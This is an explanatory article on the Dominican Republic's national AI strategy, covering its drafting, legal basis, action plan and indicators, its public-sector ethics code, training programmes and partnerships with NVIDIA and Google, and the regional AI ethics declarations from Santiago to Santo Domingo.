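# The Dominican Republic's National AI Strategy and Its AI Diplomacy

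## How the 2023 strategy was made and what it contains

The Dominican Republic's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, or ENIA (Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial), is the government's plan for developing and using AI through 2030. President Luis Abinader approved it on 11 October 2023. It mainly aims to make the country, a Caribbean state of about eleven million people, a regional AI hub that trains specialists, stores and processes data for its neighbours, and sells technology to the rest of Latin America. The Government Office of Information and Communication Technologies (OGTIC) coordinated its preparation. The text, OGTIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana*, is 105 pages long.

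### Origins and drafting

OGTIC began in 2004 as a presidential office for electronic government. A 2021 decree gave the office its present name and moved it under the Ministry of Public Administration, according to OGTIC's *Plan Estratégico Institucional (PEI) 2025-2028* (2026).

The ENIA built on two earlier policies. In August 2021 Abinader approved the Digital Agenda 2030, a general plan for digital transformation that describes AI as a source of new businesses. The National Innovation Policy 2030 followed in May 2022, along with the order to write an AI strategy. Innovation and digital transformation each had an interministerial cabinet until July 2023, when Abinader merged the two into the Cabinet of Innovation and Digital Development (the Innovation Cabinet), chaired by the Ministry of the Presidency. Bartolomé Pujals, then head of OGTIC, became its executive director and kept his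 OGTIC post, according to OGTIC's *Informe Gestión Institucional Años 2023* (2024).

Drafting took only about four months from the first working sessions to the decree. From 5 to 7 June 2023, officials, academics and companies met at separate tables on ethics, talent, data and infrastructure, and research. The list of participants in Diario Digital, a Dominican news site, includes the foreign and defence ministries, the central bank, the main public university and a fair number of technology suppliers, among them Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Cloudflare. A high-level table brought in ministers, both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court. OGTIC says twenty institutions took part in that table but lists nineteen. OGTIC also ran an open public consultation and says hundreds of people took part in the whole process. It does not record which proposals came from them, so an outsider cannot judge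 how much participants changed the strategy.

Two development banks helped with the strategy. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, advised on method. The Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI) provided a consultant and says its support included defining the strategy's axes and objectives (CABEI, 2023). OGTIC's credits list the bank's consultant as Jean García Periche, president of an organisation called GENIA Latinoamérica. According to Diario Digital's *República Dominicana ya cuenta con la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), the government announced at the launch that GENIA would also help carry out the strategy, as its partner in a regional project called Latam 4.0.

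The launch publicity put public services first. ensegundos.do's *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) reports that the ENIA would automate them, bring personalised education closer and produce software to connect citizens with the state. In the strategy's foreword, Abinader calls the country the first in Central America to launch an AI strategy. Joel Santos, the minister of the presidency, said it was the first in Central America and the Caribbean.

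The first systematic assessment of the country's readiness for AI came after the strategy. OGTIC, CAF and UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, carried it out together and meant it to inform the strategy, but OGTIC's *Estado del Ecosistema de Inteligencia Artificial en la República Dominicana* (2024) appeared in March 2024, five months after the decree.

UNESCO had a more direct influence through its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of non-binding standards that its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. OGTIC uses the Recommendation's definition of AI as information-processing technologies whose models and algorithms enable them to learn and perform cognitive tasks, with results such as predictions and decisions. OGTIC also promises a national code of ethics based on UNESCO's standards. The code would require the government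 to tell people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service, and people harmed by such a system could seek compensation.

### What Decree 498-23 does

The ENIA is government policy set by presidential decree. Congress did not vote on it, and a later president could replace it with another decree. The Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *Decreto núm. 498-23* (2023) approves the strategy together with its action plan in twelve short articles, and keeps it in force until 31 December 2030.

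Most of the duties fall on the executive branch. Every executive body must coordinate its AI projects with the Innovation Cabinet (Article 9) and include them in its own multi-year, strategic and operating plans (Article 10). The planning requirement is meant to help projects get funding, since a project that appears in no plan is unlikely to get a budget. Under Article 11, the budget office, DIGEPRES, must take the steps needed to include the strategy's priority projects in each year's budget bill. Courts, Congress and other constitutional bodies are only invited to add their own initiatives (Article 4). The Cabinet may revise objectives and targets every year but is not required to.

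The decree specifies no budget, no penalty for a ministry that ignores it and no duty for private companies. DIGEPRES has to seek appropriations, but only for initiatives that rank as priorities in the action plan. The decree describes the Innovation Cabinet as a "strategic and consultative" body. That suggests the Cabinet can ask a reluctant minister to coordinate but can hardly compel one, except through whatever influence the Ministry of the Presidency has as its chair.

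### Three objectives, and a tension between two of them

OGTIC starts from a World Bank diagnosis that the Dominican economy grew much faster than the Latin American average for two decades, but through accumulation rather than productivity, and that this kind of growth is reaching its limits. The strategy proposes to modernise industry with a "mission-oriented" policy, an idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato in which the state picks a concrete social problem and steers research money and companies towards it. Candidate missions include farming, public safety, energy efficiency, financial inclusion, health and transport. The diagnosis only loosely supports the focus on AI. The reforms that OGTIC quotes from the World Bank concern human capital, competition, innovation, inefficient public spending and resilience to shocks, and OGTIC itself chose AI as the area in which to innovate.

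Technological and data sovereignty is the objective with the most politics in it. By technological sovereignty OGTIC means the ability to develop, control and adapt technology without depending excessively on other countries or foreign companies. Data sovereignty means that the country protects the data that people and institutions generate in its territory, and has the infrastructure to store and process them at home instead of on foreign servers. (In the chapter on infrastructure "at home" becomes "in the region", which is a weaker requirement.)

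The strategy also aims to make the country a regional hub that attracts investment and specialised jobs, which is in tension with its aim of sovereignty. It sets a target of 25 regional operations of "Big Tech" companies run from the Dominican Republic, and its computing plans depend on imported graphics processors. The two aims could be compatible if foreign firms agreed to terms that kept data and know-how in the country, but OGTIC sets out no such terms. The closest measure is a planned national standard that would make open-source code the general rule for AI systems, so that their users could inspect and audit them.

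To reach these objectives the strategy has three pillars and a fourth that cuts across them:

| Pillar | Field | One measure | Entries in the action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Government | Rules for AI, and AI in public services | Revise the 2013 data protection law so that people can see, correct, limit or delete their data | 25 |
| Talent and Innovation Hub (#YoSoyFuturoRD) | Training, research and start-ups | Certify 10,000 students in basic AI skills | 22 |
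| Data Hub | Storage and computing power | Build a national computing and supercomputing network, 2023–2025 | 1 |
| Regional Scale | Cooperation with other countries | Promote common rules for exchanging data across borders, 2025–2027 | 7 |

Regional Scale is the least consistently defined of the four pillars. On the page that presents the pillars side by side, OGTIC describes it as spreading AI to every corner of the Dominican Republic. Everywhere else, "regional" refers to Latin America and the Caribbean, and the pillar includes proposals for new regional bodies such as a Latin American Council of Innovation and Knowledge.

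The strategy has a different structure in the OECD's policy catalogue. The OECD's entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA)* (2026), lists six "priority pillars", none of which is a pillar in the Dominican text or in the decree. The OECD probably took its list from a case study by the International Science Council (2025), which has a section with the same name as one of the six, "Infrastructure: the backbone".

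### The action plan, the money and the indicators

The action plan lists projects, each with a description, a responsible institution, other institutions involved and, in nearly every case, a date. OGTIC calls it a living document that the Innovation Cabinet can revise as priorities and resources change.

The plan announces 50 initiatives but lists 55 numbered entries. Intelligent Government has fifteen on governance and ethics, eight on AI in the administration and two on public-private partnerships. The Talent and Innovation Hub has fourteen on education and eight on research and development, the Data Hub has one, and Regional Scale has seven. Judging by the reference codes beside the entries, five of the objectives set out in the strategy's earlier chapters have no project, among them seed capital for start-ups and the use of AI in cybersecurity.

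The timetable is heavily front-loaded. The strategy runs to 2030, but 34 of the 55 entries have an end date of 2025 or earlier. The most striking case is the Data Hub, where a single entry covers both a decentralised data architecture and a national supercomputing network, with about two years to complete them and OGTIC as the only institution named. Other entries depend on bodies that did not yet exist. The plan makes the Talent and Innovation Hub responsible for a network of research laboratories and a data repository, but the Hub is itself a project in the plan, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society and government that the Ministry of the Presidency was to assemble.

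On financing, OGTIC argues for an "entrepreneurial state", which invests and takes risks itself instead of only cutting taxes for companies that do. Under this approach, an Innovation Support Fund would pay for research, training and start-up incubators, and would attract private partners. Loans from multilateral development banks would pay for computing equipment and add to the funding for the Talent Hub's projects. Domestic and foreign private investors would supply the rest, encouraged by some tax incentives. The Talent Hub and the Data Hub would get priority for funding. The financing chapter's only target, taken from the National Innovation Policy, is to raise spending on all research and development, not just AI, to 1% of GDP by 2030. Without costs for the individual projects, readers cannot tell whether the plan was affordable when Abinader signed it.

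The indicators are more precise. OGTIC proposes an AI Adoption Index, a set of percentages that it would mostly measure itself each year, with targets for 2025, 2027 and 2030. One is the share of ministries, general directorates, courts and legislature that have adopted AI in their work, with targets of 25%, 50% and 70% in those years.

That trajectory is clear but hard to check. OGTIC gives no starting value. It also does not define adoption, so a ministry with one chatbot could count as much as one that had reorganised its casework around AI. The office that promotes AI in government would also count the adopters. The total includes the courts and the legislature, which may stay out under the decree.

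A related indicator, the share of organisations with an ethics policy for AI, has targets of 20%, 40% and 70% for the same years. The two indicators cover different groups, so they are only roughly comparable, but OGTIC seems to have expected AI use to be somewhat more common than ethics policies until 2030. Many of the remaining indicators come from the Digital Agenda and rely on international rankings. At least one was out of date from the start, because it refers to the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, discontinued in 2021.

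### How the strategy treats risk

Two pages of the introduction cover the risks of AI. OGTIC starts with security, inequality and "digital colonisation", by which it means large technology companies extracting, owning and analysing people's data while giving them almost nothing in return. It then discusses the loss of privacy, false news, election hacking and algorithmic bias, where a system repeatedly produces unfair results for some group because of its design or data.

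The strategy then discusses superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive activity. OGTIC treats this as one possible future, and notes that large companies and several governments are investing to achieve it and that the consequences for civilisation could be unprecedented. The strategy cites a study, which it attributes to Oxford University, estimating that half of AI experts expect superintelligence by 2040 and 90% by 2075. It adds that a growing number think it could arrive before 2030. It also describes the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, in which technology leaders and scientists called on all laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months.

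This is unusually direct for a national strategy of 2023, but the proposal that follows is disappointing. OGTIC says that "for that reason" countries must work together on ethical standards, so that developers become aware of the ethical side of their work, keep bias out of their algorithms, and build in representation and social inclusion. These measures address bias but not the danger of a system that its makers cannot control, which was a large part of what the letter's signatories feared.

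The action plan has projects for most of the nearer dangers: the data protection law for privacy, the code of ethics for bias, the Data Hub for digital colonisation, and rules on removing unlawful online content for disinformation. But none of its 55 entries addresses superintelligence either. The closest are the regulatory sandboxes, in which companies would try out AI services under supervision, and a proposed ban on autonomous weapons, and neither concerns AI that escapes human control. The entries on foreign policy and regional cooperation also leave the subject out, although OGTIC says that the consensus has to be international. One could defend the lack of domestic measures, since a small country with no frontier laboratory can do little alone.

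### Who monitors it

The decree and the strategy assign monitoring to different bodies. Under Articles 7 and 8 of the decree, the Innovation Cabinet develops the method for tracking progress, monitors the projects and may update the text. In the strategy, OGTIC gives itself much of the same work, including quarterly meetings to review progress, regular evaluations of results, and the power to revise the strategy's scope when circumstances require it. A third body, the General Directorate of Innovation and Digital Development, was meant to coordinate, implement and follow up the ENIA, but it depended on a bill that was still a draft.

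In 2023 the overlap made little practical difference, because Pujals ran both OGTIC and the Cabinet's executive office. If the strategy and the decree ever conflicted, the decree should prevail, since it gives the strategy its legal force. The plan for evaluations is more worrying, because OGTIC intended to carry them out with experts from the Talent and Innovation Hub, one of the two main recipients of the strategy's money. OGTIC considered this arrangement a guarantee of objectivity.

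As of April 2026, nobody had evaluated the strategy, according to the OECD. OGTIC's *Plan Operativo Anual POA 2026* (2026) provides for six working-group sessions during the year and an updated, validated ENIA, with more coverage of AI ethics, public-sector innovation and international standards.

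## What has been carried out at home since October 2023

By December 2026, the main domestic results of the ENIA were an ethics code that binds the public sector, a free AI course with tens of thousands of registrants, and a training and research centre that the government was building with the American chipmaker NVIDIA. All three took shape between June and November 2026. Most of the action plan was due by the end of 2025, and it is unclear what happened to several of its best-known projects.

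### Laws and institutions

The government planned to create the General Directorate of Innovation and Digital Development in 2024 and to update the data protection law, Law 172-13, in 2025. The action plan also provided for a committee on regulatory sandboxes. It is unclear whether any of this has happened, or how far bills to regulate AI have advanced in Congress. Work on these projects may be continuing unannounced, since a draft can spend years in a ministry without publicity.

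The data protection law matters most of these. A new law could give people rights against private companies as well as public bodies, and a later president could not repeal it by decree.

The people in charge have also changed. Bartolomé Pujals still directed OGTIC in February 2024, but Edgar Batista held the post by June 2026. By then José Ignacio Paliza was running the Ministry of the Presidency, which Joel Santos had led when the strategy came out. The new officials still support the strategy, at least in public. In September 2026 Paliza praised the country's progress under the ENIA, according to Dominican Today's *Abinader launches “RD Inteligente” AI program to train one million Dominicans* (2026).

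### The ethics code

On 25 June 2026, during a regional summit in Santo Domingo, the government announced that it would approve an AI ethics code by decree within days (Fernández, 2026, *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*). The executive issued Decree 787-26, which approves the Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Public Services, more than four months later, on 2 November.

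OGTIC drew up the code with the government's ethics directorate, DIGEIG, and held a public consultation. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, gave technical support. All central and decentralised government bodies, including public companies, must follow the code.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, those that affect people's access to rights or social benefits, or the state's power to impose penalties. Before an agency uses such a system, it must assess the effects on ethics and rights, and a supervisory body must approve the assessment. Dominican Republic Post's *Gobierno aprueba el Código de Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a reprint from the newspaper Listín Diario, does not identify that body. The decree creates a National Council for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, with members from the state, academia and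 civil society, but it only advises and coordinates. If OGTIC is responsible for approval, it will both promote AI in government and decide which systems are safe enough to use.

The code gives citizens the right to know when AI has supported an administrative decision, to get an explanation and to ask for a human review. In Acento's *IA en el Estado*, the columnist Felicia Santana imagines someone who applies for a social benefit, is turned down, and hears only that "the system" produced the result. The agency now has to explain, in nontechnical language, which fact or criterion decided the case and how to challenge the decision. Santana points out that the constitution already guaranteed due process in administrative decisions. The code adds a specific rule for decisions that involve an algorithm.

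The code also covers the writing assistants and analysis tools that officials use every day, when these affect public functions or help produce an administrative act. This part is probably the hardest to enforce, because an agency can keep a register of the systems it buys but cannot easily tell when an official has pasted a case file into a free chatbot.

Some uses are forbidden altogether. Diario Libre's *Decreto* (2026) sums these up as mass surveillance and predictive criminal profiling, but the prohibitions in the Listín Diario account are narrower:

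- general social scoring of citizens
- mass biometric identification in public spaces without a court order
- predictive criminal profiling based on territorial or socioeconomic bias
- automated criminal sentences
- autonomous weapons
- AI that generates or spreads harmful, abusive or discriminatory content against children and adolescents

With a court order, the police could apparently still scan the faces in a crowd. They could also defend a predictive system by arguing that it relies on past offences rather than neighbourhoods, although the two are often correlated. The ban on automated sentences is hard to interpret because the code binds the administration, but the courts pass sentences. Migration control seems to fall under the general rules. The migration authorities belong to the central administration, so a system that helped decide on deportations would presumably count as high-impact.

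The code is narrower than the ENIA promised in 2023. OGTIC had planned a national code, but this one covers private companies only as suppliers to the state. The strategy also said that people harmed by an AI system could seek compensation, but neither the Listín Diario account nor Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic approves Code of Ethics for AI in public services* (2026) mentions compensation among the new rights. Still, the assessments before deployment and the right to human review give citizens more than a general statement of principles would.

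It is too early to know whether agencies will comply. They have 180 calendar days, until early May 2027 if counted from the date of the decree, to adapt their procedures, name the officials responsible and register the AI systems they already use. The register could also give OGTIC the starting figure that its indicator of AI adoption in government lacks.

### Taina and the training programmes

At the launch of the ENIA in October 2023, the government demonstrated Taina, an AI assistant for citizens piloted by GENIA Latinoamérica, whose president had worked on the strategy as a consultant. People would speak or write to Taina to request permits, renew an identity card, get a driving licence or report a traffic accident, according to DR1's *Breaking the ice for artificial intelligence to go mainstream here* (2023). It is unclear whether Taina ever became a working public service, or whether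 the master's and data science degrees planned in the strategy were ever offered.

Training for the general public has moved further. On 10 September 2026, Abinader launched RD Inteligente, a national AI literacy programme, to train one million people. That is about one in eleven inhabitants, and a hundred times the ENIA's original target of 10,000 students certified in basic AI skills. The Technological Institute of the Americas (ITLA), a public college, runs the programme, which is free and has three levels, from basic literacy to specialisation. Cueva Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Gobierno se propone capacitar a un millón de personas en inteligencia artificial* that it was already operating on the day of the launch. It is open to almost everyone, including school pupils, job seekers, teachers, soldiers, parents and small businesses. Abinader said the purpose was to make people better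 at what they already do, not to turn a million Dominicans into programmers.

The first figures came less than three weeks later. By 28 September, 54,000 people from every province had registered and 4,968 of them had completed at least one module, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *ITLA registra 54,000 participantes en programa de alfabetización en inteligencia artificial RD*. That is about 9%, which is unsurprising so soon after the launch. At the latest week's rate of 16,757 registrations, the programme would reach a million in a little over a year, but interest in free online courses tends to fall once the launch publicity is over.

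The government also estimated the value of the training at 291.6 million pesos by applying an international market price for an AI course to every registered person. It said the sum was neither income nor a cost to the state, but the estimate includes the full course price for about 49,000 people who had not yet finished one module.

The number of people who complete a level matters most, because one module does not earn a certificate. The September figures therefore do not show whether the country has reached even the 10,000 certified students of the original plan. They also cannot show whether people use AI better afterwards, which Abinader says is the programme's purpose.

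Two further announcements followed in November, and both contain only targets. ITLA expects to have 15,000 students in 2027 and to offer 70,000 scholarships for microcredentials (short courses with their own certificate), according to El Día's *El ITLA apuesta por formar técnicos en semiconductores, IA y otras áreas* (2026). The 15,000 students would not all be studying AI, since ITLA's priority fields also include semiconductors, cybersecurity, mechatronics and renewable energy.

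On 20 November the country signed cooperation agreements with the United Arab Emirates on training in AI tools and on digital and hybrid learning in schools. They include a digital education programme for 130,000 students and 25,000 teachers (Rosario, 2026, *RD firma acuerdo con Emiratos Árabes Unidos para formar a dominicanos*). Digital education covers more than AI, and these figures can't simply be added to the million of RD Inteligente because the same student or teacher could take part in both.

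### The Data Hub, NVIDIA and Google

The ENIA's Data Hub was due by 2025, but it is unclear whether the government has built any part of it. The infrastructure the government has announced since the strategy's launch comes from agreements with two American companies.

The first is with NVIDIA, which designs most of the processors used to train and run advanced AI. In October 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with the company and presented it as a way to speed up the ENIA. Dominican Today's *Government and NVIDIA sign memorandum to promote AI training, innovation, and research* (2025) lists the main elements. AI models and infrastructure would be hosted locally, to promote technological and data sovereignty. Dominicans would train through NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute and a future AI academy. INFOTEP, the national vocational training institute, would be the first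 public body to offer courses, with others to follow from 2026. The parties would also set up a centre of excellence for research and education. The government hopes to apply the technology in health, education, transport, public safety, finance and tourism.

The report gives no sum of money and does not identify who would pay for the computers. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend and creates few firm obligations, so it is weak evidence that any hardware will arrive.

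The visible progress has been on the centre of excellence, CEIA-RD. Paliza started construction on 22 June 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Gobierno deja iniciada la construcción del Centro de Excelencia en Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The site is the Santo Domingo Cyber Park, a technology park that is a partner in the project along with the Ministry of the Presidency, OGTIC, ITLA and NVIDIA. ITLA leads the academic side and will offer specialised courses, international certifications and teacher training, and carry out applied research, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *ITLA asume liderazgo académico del primer Centro de Excelencia en Inteligencia Artificial*.

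In early September Abinader said the centre would be ready by the end of the year (El Día, *Abinader adelanta acuerdo con Nvidia y centro de excelencia en inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Three weeks later Mite Nishio, an adviser to OGTIC, said a first stage would open in November (El Día, *Centro de Excelencia en Inteligencia Artificial de RD abrirá primera etapa*, 2026). There appears to have been no news of an opening by early December, but the president's deadline had not yet passed.

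The second agreement is with Google. In his annual address to the National Assembly on 27 February 2026, President Luis Abinader said that Google would build an "international digital exchange port" in the country with an investment of more than 500 million dollars (*Discurso del Presidente Luis Abinader*, 2026). He described it as the first in Latin America and the eighth in the world. It would include a data hub and submarine cables to data centres in the United States.

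This data hub has a different purpose from the one in the ENIA. Google's project would make the country a junction for internet traffic between North, Central and South America, while the ENIA's Data Hub was meant to give Dominicans their own storage and computing power. Better cables could help with the ENIA's goal, since a regional data centre needs fast connections, but they also make it easier to keep Dominican data in the United States. Abinader presented Google's project as a way to attract technology companies, so it fits the aim of becoming a regional hub better than the aim of sovereignty.

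Whether the NVIDIA agreement fits the sovereignty aim depends on the kind of sovereignty. It could help with data sovereignty. If the state runs AI models on computers in Santo Domingo instead of renting the same capacity abroad, it does not have to send medical or tax records to a foreign server, and it can decide who has access to them.

The arrangement with NVIDIA is harder to reconcile with technological sovereignty, which rules out excessive dependence on foreign suppliers. NVIDIA supplies the hardware, provides some of the training and is a partner in the research centre. Engineers who learn on its software will tend to write programs for its chips, which makes it expensive to change supplier later. The United States also controls exports of advanced chips, so the Dominican government would depend on decisions in Washington as well as on the company.

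The Dominican Republic cannot realistically make its own processors, and most governments that want computing power are in the same position. Some of what people learn, such as how to prepare data or test a model, would be useful on any machine. The dependence would become excessive if the state could not leave the partnership, but a contract can address this, for example by requiring that models and data can move to other equipment. The ethics code already requires public bodies to make their suppliers guarantee traceability, cybersecurity and "sovereign control" of Dominicans' data, and to avoid "black box" systems that the state cannot audit. If the government applies those conditions to the computing partnership too, its claim to be promoting sovereignty will be much more convincing.

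### International rankings

Officials have used international rankings as evidence that the strategy is working. In early 2024 Pujals credited the ENIA with the country's place in the Government AI Readiness Index 2023, where it ranked 7th of 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and 66th of 193 worldwide, according to DR1's *DR ranks 7th of 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries* (2024). Brazil, Chile, Uruguay, Colombia, Argentina and Peru ranked higher in the region.

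Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm, compiles the index to estimate how ready governments are to use AI in public services. It combines 39 indicators on government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2023 edition came out in December 2023, two months after Abinader approved the ENIA, so the country's score could reflect the existence of the strategy but not its implementation. The accompanying report mentioned the ENIA as a significant development in the region, so the document itself plausibly raised the score. Oxford Insights has since published newer editions, and the 2023 position may no longer hold.

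The government has also cited the Global Index on Responsible AI 2024, in which the country ranked first among nine Caribbean countries. The index covers human rights, governance and the capacity to use AI responsibly, so it is a better guide to safeguards than to technical readiness. It predates the ethics code by two years, but a future edition could reflect the code. By then it should also be clear how many agencies met the May 2027 deadline.

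## Regional declarations on AI ethics, from Santiago in 2023 to Santo Domingo in 2026

In the ENIA, the Dominican government planned to lead Latin America by creating new institutions, but it gained influence mainly by joining ministerial meetings that Chile, UNESCO and CAF had started. Four regional declarations on AI followed between October 2023 and June 2026, none of them legally binding. The country now chairs the group responsible for implementing the latest one.

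### What the strategy proposed for the region

The broadest proposal was LATAM 4.0, a coalition of governments, companies, universities and civil society organisations. It would produce an AI strategy for all of Latin America and promote exports of advanced technology within the region. OGTIC set a 2030 deadline for it.

OGTIC expected the foreign ministry to create the Latin American Council of Innovation and Knowledge (CLIC) in 2024, and described it as the first international agency in Latin America for AI research and development. Half of Latin American countries were to join by 2025, three quarters by 2027 and all by 2030.

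The government also wanted two agreements on principles by 2025. One was an ethics code for the Central American Integration System (SICA), a bloc that includes the Dominican Republic. The other was an agreement in the Americas to defend democratic values in AI, which it hoped to negotiate with political allies such as the Alliance for Development in Democracy.

None of these projects appears in the declarations of Santiago and Montevideo or in the first regional roadmap. In October 2024, governments listed the networks they wanted to work with, naming eLAC (the region's digital agenda) and Red GEALC (its network of e-government offices). The CLIC was due by the end of that year, so its absence from the list suggests that it had not become a recognised regional body. The Dominican government may have pursued the four projects through other channels, and LATAM 4.0 is not due until 2030, but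 it is unclear how far any of them got.

The agreement on democratic values would have been hard to fit into the UNESCO process. Under the ENIA, the partners were supposed to share those values, but the ministerial meetings are open to every government in the region, including Cuba's and Venezuela's.

In the action plan, the country also made a more modest promise to take part in the regional AI ethics forums that UNESCO and CAF were promoting. It has clearly kept that one.

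### Santiago and Cartagena

The first summit took place in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023, twelve days after Abinader approved the ENIA. Its declaration has no list of signatories, but InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the Dominican Republic among the 20 countries that met to sign it. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) gives the same list.

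Most of the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) consists of principles taken from UNESCO's Recommendation. The governments promised to take account of two UNESCO tools, one for assessing a country's readiness for AI and one for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. They also agreed to start analysing whether they needed new laws on AI, but did not commit to passing any.

In the more distinctive part of the text, the ministers complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They wanted Latin Americans to take part in research and development instead of only supplying raw data and low-value manual labelling. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by December, and Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's science minister, said it would be historic if the region could arrive as a bloc.

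The ministers created the Regional Working Group, chaired by Chile, to prepare for an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. Each country agreed to name a contact person.

Colombia hosted the next meeting in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, outside the numbered series of ethics summits. The meeting's stated aim was to contribute to the debate on AI ecosystems, education and governance, and the ministers stressed the need for closer digital cooperation ahead of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement due the following month. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) lists its 17 participants, including the Dominican Republic. Six of the Santiago countries are missing, including Mexico, Jamaica and Venezuela, while Panama, Guyana and Curaçao are new. Cuba entered a reservation because one paragraph thanked organisations that do not represent every country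 in the region.

The Cartagena text has more on industry and education than the Santiago one. The governments said they would exchange knowledge about computing capacity and AI in public services, and promote good practice in building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese with data that reflect the region's cultures. They also agreed to seek common positions in international forums. Almost all the commitments are to "promote", "encourage" or "recognise" something, so it would be hard to show that a government had broken one. It is unclear what the Dominican delegation argued for at either meeting.

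### Montevideo and the first roadmap

The second ethics summit, held in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024, produced the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), which approved a roadmap for 2024–2025, made the summit an annual event and passed the leadership of the Regional Working Group from Chile to Uruguay. The declaration names no signatories, but the Dominican Republic almost certainly supported it, since the 20 participating countries unanimously chose the country to host the next summit, according to Diario Digital.

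The Montevideo declaration omits the intergovernmental council that ministers had wanted in Santiago, and instead turns the Working Group into a space for "permanent dialogue". It also stresses each country's power to set its own AI policy. Governments seem to have settled for a committee of officials, which is cheaper than a new international body and needs no treaty.

The *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024) promised eleven products under five lines of action:

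| Line of action | Products planned for 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A survey of AI rules in the region; a method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance; a subgroup on disinformation |
| Talent and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges on women in AI and a guide to gender in digital policy; a study of racism and discrimination in AI for public security |
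| Environment and climate | A guide to using AI for disaster resilience and conservation; a study of AI's own environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; guidelines on governing the data used to train algorithms |

Everything except the data guidelines was to be ready within 12 months. The Working Group would check progress every six months, and UNESCO and CAF would provide technical help and money. But the roadmap sets no budget and makes no individual country responsible for any product. It is vaguer about responsibility than the ENIA's action plan, which assigns a Dominican institution to each project.

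Several of the products would suit a country like the Dominican Republic. UNESCO and CAF offered to help any government apply the method for designing regulation, and OGTIC had an ethics code to write. The study of computing demand was meant to cover shared centres and joint financing, which might have been a cheaper way to get a supercomputer than the ENIA's plan for a national network.

### A summit that came late

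Bartolomé Pujals, who was still head of OGTIC in October 2024, wanted the Dominican summit to be practical. He proposed a session in which countries would demonstrate their AI systems to each other, and a portfolio of cooperation projects to help governments adopt the best ones. He also wanted the summit to discuss interoperability (the ability of different countries' systems to exchange data) and an AI model in Dominican Spanish.

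Under the Montevideo declaration, the next summit should have taken place in 2025. It opened on 25 June 2026, almost 21 months after the previous one. In an undated blog post, *Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, the consultancy BABL AI expected the Dominican Republic to host it "later this year". That would be consistent with a summit planned for 2025 and then postponed, but it is weak evidence. It is unclear whether the government ever set an earlier date or why the meeting came so late. The first roadmap ran out at the end of 2025, so the delay left the region without a current one for about six months.

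### What Santo Domingo agreed

Delegates from more than 20 countries attended the third summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026. Fernández reported that Edgar Batista, Pujals's successor, spoke about the need for rules on AI. The hosts announced their own ethics code on the opening day.

The declaration approves a second roadmap, for 2026–2027, with the same five lines of action as the first. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in its policy catalogue, the governments see this as a move from planning to implementation. They again set themselves 12 months, which would end in about June 2027. The main outputs are:

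- a Regional Group of Disinformation and AI Specialists
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents
- an open online course on AI skills and on including gender in public policy
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and on data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new uses of data

The disinformation group is the most developed of these. It will bring together technical specialists, academics and international organisations to monitor false information, collect evidence and build tools for a coordinated response, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). Countries in the region have good reason to do this work together, because they hold frequent elections and use social networks heavily, and a false story in Spanish can easily cross several borders.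 Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false in what generative models produce, so the group will not be able to rely on a technical fix.

The data standard could matter most to the Dominican Republic. The ENIA promised common rules for exchanging data across borders by 2027, and a country that wants to store and process its neighbours' data needs those neighbours to use compatible systems. Whether the standard helps will depend on how many governments adopt it.

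The declaration also makes the Regional Working Group a permanent body that monitors the roadmap and updates its outputs. It establishes annual summits too, although ministers had already done so in Montevideo and then missed the first deadline.

DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that the Dominican Republic took over the chair of the Working Group for 2026–2027 at the close of the summit. Its two predecessors, Chile and Uruguay, were among the three leaders in the 2024 Latin American AI Index, while the Dominican Republic was in the middle category of "adopters". The chair is therefore a promotion for Dominican diplomacy, but the country has less expertise to offer the group than Chile or Uruguay had.

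### Since the summit

By early December 2026, nearly half of the roadmap's 12 months had passed, and it was unclear whether any of the outputs was ready. Studies and courses usually appear towards the end of such a schedule, so this alone is not a cause for concern.

At the start of October, Santo Domingo hosted a second regional gathering, which combined the ninth ministerial meeting on digital government in the Americas with the annual meeting of Red GEALC. Officials discussed AI alongside digital identity, cybersecurity, interoperability and digital public infrastructure, according to Acento's *República Dominicana impulsa una nueva etapa de transformación digital* (2026). At the end, more than 20 countries approved a Ministerial Declaration of Santo Domingo (Despertar Matinal, *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo*, 2026). This declaration is separate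 from the June declaration on AI ethics and came out of a different process. Hosting both meetings gave OGTIC a chance to connect them, which is useful because the first roadmap had named Red GEALC as a partner.

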